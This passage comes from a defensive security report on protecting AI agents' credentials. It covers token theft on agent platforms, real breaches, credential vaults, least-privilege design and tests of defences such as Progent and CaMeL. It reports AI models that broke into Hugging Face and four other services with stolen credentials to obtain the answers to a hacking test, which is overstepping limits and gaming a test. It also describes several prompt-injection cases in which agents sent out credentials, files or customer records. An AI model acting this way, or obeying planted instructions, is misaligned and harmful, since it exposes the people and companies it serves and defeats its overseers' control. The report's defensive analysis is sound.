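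In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber found the reverse problem in another Vertex AI service, which runs Ray, a software library for spreading heavy computing work across many machines. The service account had permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which could have let a thief move from one identity to the next, but the token's narrower scope prevented this. The token still allowed reading and writing in storage buckets, logs and databases.

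If Google had relied on only one of the two checks, a thief could have done more in each case.

### Insiders with few permissions

Shparaga and Hasson wanted to know how little access someone inside a company would need to steal an agent's token. The question also matters for an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

On the platform Unit 42 studied, an employee with permission to update an agent could replace the code of one of its tools and obtain the service account's token when someone used the tool. The token gave access to the company's storage, even if the employee had no permission to read it, and to chat sessions and the agents' memories. For the shop, the sessions and memories would include customers' conversations with the support agent and any password Dana had typed. The account's permissions also covered changes to memories, so a thief could probably plant a note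 for the agent to read in a later conversation.

With Ray, an employee whose role was supposedly read-only could get full administrator control of the main machine and use it to get the token. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that both services were "working as intended", but forwarded their report to its product team.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a similar problem on Amazon's platform. AgentCore has four kinds of environment, for running agents, managed agents, code and web browsers. All four supply credentials the same way, and any code running inside one can read them.

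For the two kinds that run agents, a single permission was enough. It lets its holder run commands directly in the agent's environment. These commands bypass the model, so it can't refuse them, and they also bypass the agent's other safety controls. Amazon advises customers to give this permission only to people who need it, but its own ready-made "full access" policy includes it.

The thief's access depends on the account attached to that agent. If the thief is also allowed to create new agents and assign accounts to them, they can pick a more powerful account. Customers don't have to attach an account to the code and browser environments, and without one there is no credential to steal.

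The shop might not notice the theft. By default, Amazon's main audit log records the creation of these environments but not the requests a thief would use to read the credentials. The shop can turn on more detailed logging, but for the code environment, that log stores the output of each command, including any credentials the command read, so the shop would have another copy to protect.

Palo Alto Networks, XM Cyber and BeyondTrust sell products that address these problems, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the basic facts are largely undisputed. Amazon documents how its metadata service provides credentials, and Google defended its design as intended. The researchers didn't need to fool a model, so a copy of one wouldn't have helped them.

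### When a stolen credential leads to a model

Credential theft can come before extraction. Unit 42 could use the stolen token to read agent code, which would help someone build a replica of an agent even though the code isn't a model. An agent's code often contains its system prompt and tool descriptions word for word, while probing tends to produce an approximate version with some invented details. The code may also show how the software enforces the agent's rules, which an attacker can't learn from the prompt alone.

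Unit 42 doesn't report finding any model weights. But if the shop had fine-tuned its own model, it might have stored the weights in a storage bucket in the same project. A thief with a token that grants read access to every bucket could then download the weights and have an exact copy of the model.

By that point, the thief could already read the invoices, so the copied model would mainly help them reach things the token didn't give access to. The thief could search the model's weights for keys it had memorised from the shop's old tickets, or use the copy to test a malicious ticket that would make the agent send email.

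Misused access can also let people use a model that its developer has restricted. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to the company's services to reach Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. The worker then reportedly gave a small group of colleagues access. They could use the model but did not get its weights. Being able to use a model is enough to start training an imitation, as the resellers showed when they used stolen API keys in the campaigns against Claude.

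### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies connected Drift to their customer databases and mailboxes through OAuth, so Drift held tokens for many businesses.

The theft started with Salesloft's GitHub account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's update on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders had access to the account between March and June 2025. During that time, they downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the update, Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

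*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 to at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. They then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google's investigators believe that finding credentials was the campaign's main purpose. The intruders also queried support cases, where a customer like Dana might type a password.

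On August 9, the intruders used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same company. The damage to each customer therefore depended heavily on what the customer had allowed Drift to do.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. By August 28, Larsen and colleagues were advising every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google also revoked the email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

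Revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel the passwords and keys in the exported records, so each affected company had to search its own data for these credentials and replace them. Meanwhile, Salesloft worked with Mandiant to remove the intruders and strengthen its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

Someone could have copied whatever model answered Drift's website visitors without getting any of these tokens. The intruders took them from the cloud environment.

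### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a large public website for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that in July 2026, an intruder used a dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's processing software and run code on one of its machines.

The intruder gained wider control of that machine and collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters (groups of machines that work together). Over a weekend, the intruder moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. When it published this account, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

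The company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched. It then began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. Commercial models blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also avoided sending the credentials in the logs to another company.

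The intruder was an AI system, and Hugging Face didn't yet know which model it used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and obtained solutions from the production database.

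OpenAI later added that its models had found publicly exposed credentials during the same incident and used them to enter four accounts on four other services. The models relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. They only read information in the other two and didn't use those accounts to get into Hugging Face. An exposed key can therefore lead to a break-in at a service unrelated to the intended target.

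The intruder was an AI system, but OpenAI was running its models itself, so nobody had extracted them. The intruder got into Hugging Face through a flaw in how the company processed files, which a human attacker could also have exploited.

### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them to Anthropic. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT.

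Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of systems but said they never reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and failing to disclose all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

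Chowdhary notes that nobody has named the vendors or the flaws involved. The account doesn't identify a credential either, so we can't tell whether one powerful token gave access to several systems or the agents found a separate way into each. This makes the case weak evidence about how far an attacker can get with one credential. It does show that intruders can get sensitive information from an AI company without going through its model. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its model weights also held.

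### Did a copied model start any of these incidents?

None of the three incidents is known to have begun with an extracted model. The accounts of the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases describe other ways in. Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders entered its GitHub account, but nothing in the published findings suggests that an extracted model was involved.

The closest link between extraction and exposed credentials is still the customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, but a copied model didn't expose the credentials in those requests either.

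Three cases can't establish that attackers never use copies, and rehearsal on a copy would be especially hard to detect because the shop's logs would contain only the hostile ticket the attacker finally sent. Investigators could find out what that ticket made the agent do, but they might never learn that the attacker had practised first.

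## Does keeping secrets away from the model stop theft?

A credential vault can stop a hijacked agent from revealing a credential, because neither the model nor the code it writes receives one. The few published tests support this, although the vaults' makers ran most of them. A vault doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to misuse an action it is allowed to take. It also gathers credentials in one place, where a single break-in can expose them all.

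### How the support agent sends an email through a vault

Suppose the appliance shop moves its mail token from the agent software's settings, where an add-on could read it, to a vault that runs separately from the agent.

1. An administrator stores the mail token in the vault under the name "support mail", along with the mail service's address.
2. When the agent has a reply for Dana, the model outputs a request that names the "support mail" connection and gives the recipient, subject and text.
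3. The agent software passes the request to the vault, which checks that it is going to the stored address and refuses it otherwise.
4. The vault adds the token and sends the request to the mail service.
5. The vault passes the mail service's confirmation back without the token, and the agent software adds it to the context window.

The model can't repeat a token it has never received, even if an attacker asks for it in thousands of ways or practises on an exact copy of the model's weights.

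Some programs won't run unless they find a key in their settings. For these programs, *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes giving the agent a random placeholder, which software outside the agent's virtual machine replaces with the real secret in requests to the right service. The same software blocks both the placeholder and the real secret anywhere else in the traffic it inspects.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise that shows what can happen without this separation. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a filter looking for planted text had nothing unusual to catch. The company's engineers concluded that only limits on which files the agent could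 read and where it could send data would have worked.

### What a vault has to guarantee

The agent, its add-ons and any code the model writes must all be unable to read the secret. Secure storage isn't enough if the agent software then fetches the secret. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Sandbox security*, warns that a stored secret is still exposed once someone injects it into the agent's environment. Products sold as vaults differ in whether they give the secret to the agent software. The sample code in *Handling Third-Party Access Tokens Securely in AI Agents*, from the login company Auth0, does give it the access token. That design helps prevent the agent from fetching the wrong user's token, but a malicious add-on in the same program might still read the token the agent fetches.

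The vault must also send each secret only to its intended service. Otherwise, an attacker could have it send the mail token to a server they control. All seven models that Ahmed and colleagues tested gave account details to unsafe login pages, so the model can't be relied on to check the destination.

Finally, the agent's environment must not give access to any other usable credentials. If the agent's code could still get a token from a cloud metadata service, as Unit 42's agent did on Google's platform, a thief could use that token and bypass the vault. Some credential may have to remain, but its permissions can be limited. For example, the key that OpenAI leaves readable in an agent's environment only allows that environment to connect.

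*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls before adding credentials, and notes that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it. If the gateway holds all the credentials, a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

### Sixteen checks on one commercial vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested these guarantees on Corvic Security Vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They all work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. In September 2026, they ran two experiments in sandboxes where the platform's agents run code, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. They decided what result each check should give before running it.

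| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Can code in the sandbox read the secret? | They found no secret in the program's 20 environment variables (settings it receives when it starts), and none of 12 common credential files existed |
| Does the vault log in to the intended service? | GitHub accepted a request even though the code had supplied no credential |
| Does the secret reach other services? | Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no credential, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had none |
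| Can the code get a cloud identity instead? | Requests to Google's and Amazon's metadata services timed out |

All 16 checks had the expected security outcome. The successful GitHub login matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

The FRED connection didn't work. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to send it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues present the failure as evidence that storing a credential centrally doesn't ensure that it is configured correctly. The failure also makes the clean result from the other websites weaker evidence, because without a successful login there was no proof that the vault was using a working key. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, but it covers only one connection.

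Sixteen hand-picked checks can't show how often a vault would fail. The researchers didn't test several ways a secret might escape:

- a service that redirects the request to a different address
- a change in which server an approved name points to
- theft of a token while the vault is renewing it
- tools that operate a web browser
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over

The browser gap matters for an agent that logs in to websites, where the danger is a fake page. The researchers also didn't verify how the vault encrypts tokens, keeps customers apart or restricts its own administrators, and they didn't try to hijack an agent in either experiment. They suggest measuring the remaining danger directly by running an established set of prompt injection tests against an agent with a vault.

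### Tests of similar vaults

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) compared their prototype vault with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. When a prompt tried to get the agent to reveal a web API key, both of those setups leaked it every time and the vault never did. None of the three leaked the key for logging in to another computer, so the vault showed no advantage there. It added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

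They also tried to get each agent to use its credentials for something outside its permissions. This never succeeded, even in the setups without a vault, so the test can't show whether CapSeal reduces misuse.

Pluto Security (2026), an outside security company, examined the vault in Anthropic's hosted agent service, running commands inside the service's sandbox in April. Its researchers couldn't reach the cloud metadata service, connect directly to the internet or reuse one container's network token in another. They concluded that credentials in the vault never enter the sandbox, and called this the platform's strongest security property. Their post describes the sandbox tests in more detail than the vault tests, and relies on Anthropic's own description of the vault.

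The vault protects only what the customer puts in it. Pluto Security confirmed that an agent can read its environment variables, attached files and system prompt, so a token in any of those is exposed. Pluto Security adds that tools the customer writes run in the customer's own application and that neither the sandbox nor the vault protects them.

In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki also judged the separation sound but identified two limits. The vault can't narrow a token's scope, so an agent using a Slack token that permits reading and posting can do both. The service also handles access tokens for code repositories differently, building them into the sandbox's link to the repository. The agent doesn't have to handle these tokens, but hi120ki doesn't report trying to read one from the link.

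These reviews are useful because their writers didn't build the vault. But no outside team appears to have attacked a working agent with a vault and measured both stolen credentials and misused actions.

### Misusing an action without seeing the secret

Suppose the support agent obeys a hostile ticket and emails the shop's invoices to an outside address. The model names the storage connection to fetch the invoices and the mail connection to send them, and the vault adds the right token to each request. Both requests go to approved services, so they pass the destination check. The attacker receives the invoices without ever seeing a token, because the agent is still a confused deputy.

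A copy of the model is therefore still useful to this attacker. Practising on it may help them find a ticket whose instructions the real agent will follow, although it can't reveal a token stored only in the vault.

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

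| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A credential is sent to another service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connection permits too much | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A log or error message leaks a secret | 16 | 8 |
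| Someone configures a connection wrongly | 9 | 6 |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities, so a fall from 20 to 15 doesn't mean a quarter fewer attacks. Their order is still plausible. A vault does a lot to prevent theft but very little to limit a connection that has too many permissions, since a token that can delete files can still delete them when the vault adds it. The fall from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection is harder to assess because the experiments included no injections. The first rating also assumes that people use the vault. If Dana types her password into a ticket, the password still enters the context window.

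Security companies have demonstrated misuse of this kind on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without programming. For Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers built a travel agent with invented customer data. The agent had permission to update bookings so that customers could change their dates. That permission also covered the price, and the researchers got the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. They also obtained other customers' card details by giving the agent a few booking numbers and asking about each one.

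Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack more like the one on the shop. The researchers built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. They first got the replica to reveal its tools and file names, then sent it an email with planted instructions that used those details. It replied with dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce account.

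Neither attack required a credential. Researchers ran both on test agents they had built, so the results show that misuse is possible but not how common it is. Microsoft blocked Zenity's original messages in April 2025, apparently with a filter, but Zenity Labs warns that other wordings can still get through. A year later, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded another security company's finding that attackers could extract company data through public forms connected to Copilot Studio and Salesforce agents. Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches.

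An attacker can also steal files by supplying their own credential. Anthropic describes a weakness in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's service was on the list of approved destinations because Cowork needs it to run. The company fixed the problem by rejecting any credential except the one it had issued to that session.

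### Does a vault create a bigger target?

A vault that serves many agents keeps in one place credentials that would otherwise be stored separately. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, describes the danger as "one intrusion, many victims". Jin and colleagues likewise call the trusted component in their design a high-value target.

When thieves steal from a company that holds other businesses' tokens, many of those businesses can be affected. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift thefts might have affected, according to CyberScoop. In June 2026, intruders got into Klue, a business intelligence service, with an old test credential that nobody had cancelled. They then added code to collect customers' OAuth tokens, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026). At least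 five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) links the Drift and Klue thefts, and another through the software company Gainsight, to one criminal group.

It's unclear from the accounts whether Drift or Klue used a vault, but a vault shared by many companies would hold the same kind of tokens. Encrypting stored tokens wouldn't necessarily have stopped the code planted at Klue, because software has to decrypt a token to use it.

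People inside a company may also be able to use a vault they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use any vault in it. As hi120ki points out, an employee could start an agent with a colleague's vault and read that colleague's documents, again without seeing a token. hi120ki released an interface that restricts users to their own credentials.

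The main reply to the objection is that companies without a vault still have credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys scattered across settings files, some readable by every user of the machine. The designers moved the keys to a separate component beside each agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The analysis found that 53 percent of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal tokens.

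As an invented example, suppose 200 shops keep keys in their own files and each has a 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, so an average of four shops a year lose their keys. If all 200 use one vault with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a break-in, the average falls to one shop a year, but a single break-in exposes all 200. Fewer shops lose their keys on average with the vault as long as its yearly risk stays below 2 percent. A shop that runs a vault for its own four credentials avoids most of the shared exposure, but it then has to secure the vault itself.

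A vault also makes recovery easier because the owner can replace a credential in one place. Anthropic's vault passes the replacement to agents that are already running. To limit what a break-in exposes, Auth0 separates credentials by user, and Jin and colleagues propose running the vault in a protected area of the computer's hardware.

Ganesan objects that the secrets in a vault are usually still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who steals them. He proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, held in hardware that never releases it, and issuing access tokens that work only with that key. A stolen token would then be useless by itself. He hasn't built a full implementation, and for services that accept only ordinary tokens, his design would still need a component that stores them.

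## How does least privilege limit the damage?

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential or a hijacked agent. The limits are most reliable when ordinary software outside the model enforces them, but they can't prevent harm from actions the agent needs for its job. They also don't stop anyone from copying the model or recovering keys it memorised from other people's public code, because neither depends on what the operator's own access tokens permit.

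### Five ways to narrow a permission

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Companies have mostly set permissions by role instead, because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

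The appliance shop can narrow its support agent's access in five ways.

| What to limit | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One service account for all the shop's programs | An account that only the support agent uses |
| Action | Read, write, delete and share files | Read files |
| Resource | All 40 of the shop's storage folders | The folder of warranty terms and invoices |
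| Destination | Email to any address | Email to the address on the customer's account |
| Time | 90 days | 15 minutes |

The destination limit is easy to overlook because OAuth scopes rarely include one. A typical mail token permits sending email to anyone, so the shop has to check the recipient in its own software.

### How far a token reaches

With invented numbers, the shop could compare two storage tokens by multiplying three of these limits together:

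reach = folders × actions × hours

The broad token covers 40 folders and 4 actions for 90 days (2,160 hours), which is 40 × 4 × 2,160 = 345,600 folder-action-hours. The narrow token covers 1 folder and 1 action for 15 minutes, which is 0.25 folder-action-hours, or about 1.4 million times less.

The risk has fallen by much less than that. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter lifetime, which contributes a factor of 8,640, compared with 40 for the folders and 4 for the actions. But a thief who is ready to use the token may need very little time. If the folder holds 3,000 invoices and the thief's program downloads ten a second, downloading them all will take five minutes.

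The formula also weights every folder and action equally, although product photos are worth much less to a thief than the invoices, and deleting a file may do more harm than reading it. It leaves out how likely a theft is and whether the thief can keep requesting new tokens.

A short lifetime helps much more when someone finds the token later. A 15-minute token in last week's log has already expired, and so has one that a fine-tuned model memorised from old tickets. The shop could greatly reduce the danger from memorised credentials by using only short-lived tokens, although it would still have to keep passwords like Dana's out of the training data.

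### Separate access for each agent and each customer

In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register. If the support agent has its own account, the shop can cut off that agent without stopping the stock-control program, and can tell from the logs which of the two read a file. When it announced the guidance, the NSA (2026) warned that a single compromise can do more damage when an agent has too many privileges.

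Giving an agent its own identity on Google's Vertex AI means using a service account made for that agent instead of the default one that Unit 42 tested.

Formal standards for agents' identities are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for the US standards agency NIST. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

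An agent with its own account can still have the same access for every customer. Anyone who hijacks the support agent can then reach everyone's invoices. The shop could avoid this by having each customer delegate access to their own records, using an extension of OAuth called token exchange:

1. Dana logs in to the shop's website and opens her ticket. The login service issues a token that represents her.
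2. The agent software sends this token to the login service and asks for a narrower one, for reading invoices only.
3. The login service issues a token that names Dana as the customer and can also name the support agent as the program acting for her.
4. The invoice service returns Dana's invoices and refuses requests for anyone else's.

A stranger who opens a hostile ticket can then get only their own invoices, however completely they control the agent. I think this would protect the shop's customers more than any other change on this list. But it requires customers to log in, since anyone can forge the sender's address on an ordinary email. It also requires an invoice service that records who owns each invoice, which a shared storage folder doesn't do. More than half of the tools that Zang and colleagues examined had no permissions of their own, so many operators would have to rebuild something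 to delegate access this way.

### Tokens that work in one place or for one holder

A login service can write the intended recipient into a token, so that the help desk rejects a token meant for the mail service. This stops a malicious or hacked service from using the tokens it receives to access other services, but a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was meant for.

Another OAuth extension, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), makes a token useless without a matching secret key:

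1. The agent software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests a token, it uses the private key to sign a short proof. The login service ties the token to the public key.
3. For every later request, the software signs a new proof that includes the type of request, the web address and the time.
4. The service accepts the token only if the proof is valid and comes from the same pair of keys.

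An attacker who finds a DPoP token in a log or an error message can't use it without the private key, which isn't stored there. An attacker running code inside the agent's environment may be able to copy the key too. Keeping the key in hardware, as Ganesan proposes, prevents copying, but the attacker could still use the hardware to sign requests while their code is running. If a hostile ticket hijacks the model, the agent software will sign the resulting requests as usual.

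### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules affect how widely developers adopt these limits. Under its current rules, authorisation is optional, and tools that run on the same computer as the agent should take their credentials from the environment, where other code may be able to read them.

The rules for remote tools that use authorisation are strictest about where a token works. The agent software must name the server it wants a token for. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass along any other token. Tokens must not appear in web addresses, which often end up in logs.

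The rules on scopes are mostly recommendations. A server should state which scopes a request needs, and the agent software should ask for only those. If the server doesn't state them, the software asks for every scope the server advertises, which is supposed to be a minimal set. When a later request needs more, the software asks for a new token that covers both the old and new scopes.

Permissions can therefore build up. Suppose the support agent starts out reading tickets and one day needs to issue a refund. Its new token permits both, and the procedure has no step for removing the refund permission afterward. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise revoking such extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends, which the shop would have to arrange itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that permissions follow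 the current task instead of staying with the agent.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a revision dated July 28, also bars agent software from reusing credentials from one login service with another. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the revision adds no fundamentally new authorisation concepts and that OAuth practitioners have known these measures for years. The remaining problem is getting developers to use them.

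### Checking every tool call outside the model

Tokens limit what a service will accept. The agent software can apply finer rules before it sends a request, for example by checking an email's recipient. These checks are ordinary code, so persuasive text doesn't affect them. They block a forbidden request even if the attacker perfected the ticket that prompted it on an exact copy of the model.

A simple form of least privilege gives the agent only the tools its task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the banking and Slack tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Hofer and colleagues used. The agent ran in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating-system kernel, with connections only to the functions each task required. Injected text led the model to attempt 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. This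 is good evidence that the kernel can enforce the restriction, but the count excludes attacks that used permitted functions, and the shop's attacker needs only the storage and mail tools.

The Progent system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks the arguments of each tool call. For Dana's ticket, its rules might let the model read files only in the warranty folder and send email only to Dana's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the model why, so it can try something else.

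Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Hostile text could influence those proposals. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

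A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, the new rules can't allow anything the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used AgentDojo and another set of simulated agents called ASB.

| Test | Model running the agent | Without Progent (%) | With Progent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9 | 1.0 |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3 | 3.9 |
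| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, Progent approved every request for wider permissions in these tests. The approval step therefore did not contribute to the low attack success rates, which depended on the drafting model proposing sensible rules even after it had read hostile text. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, while 2.5 percent succeeded when the initial rules were left unchanged.

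*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hand-written rules are prone to error and that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver detects such a change, but a person still has to reject it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

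### Planning before reading anything hostile

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For a warranty question, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A planning model reads the trusted request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the product, looks up the warranty and sends a reply.
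2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves understanding the ticket, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each result with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules and refuses any call that breaks them.

Hostile text can make the second model return a false answer, but it can't add a step to the program. Practicing on a copy of the model helps an attacker much less here, because even a perfect attack on the second model controls only a value, such as a product name or an address. A false address could still do harm if the program sends an email to it, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules.

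*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) tests the design on groups of agents in which one agent gives work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for this and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL: attacks that succeeded (%) | CaMeL on each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
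| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details, then passed a summary to a messaging agent. An instruction hidden in the database was passed along with the summary. The messaging agent's planner treated it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends such material through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't access.

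The newest models in the table resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the model. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker, which hijacked several 2026 models, would have been a harder test. The test also ran without CaMeL's rules on data, so the results cover only its protection of the plan.

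That protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the planner has to write its program before it has seen any tool's output. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's original results more favourably, saying that it eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. The loss probably depends a lot on the task, and a shop that answers only a few kinds of ticket may lose less than these averages.

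Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that runs before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_direct_msg ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any path that sends a direct message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the planner for repair. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

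### When the customer is the attacker

Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trustworthy. That suits a personal assistant, whose owner has no reason to attack it. But the person who opens a ticket with the shop may be an attacker. If the software based the agent's permissions on the ticket, the attacker could use it to request broad ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for task-based permissions in general.

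The shop should therefore base the agent's permissions on its own standing instructions and treat every ticket as untrusted. Allowing replies only to the sender's address isn't enough, because the sender of a hostile ticket is the thief. The shop also needs to restrict which invoices the agent can read for that sender, as token exchange would.

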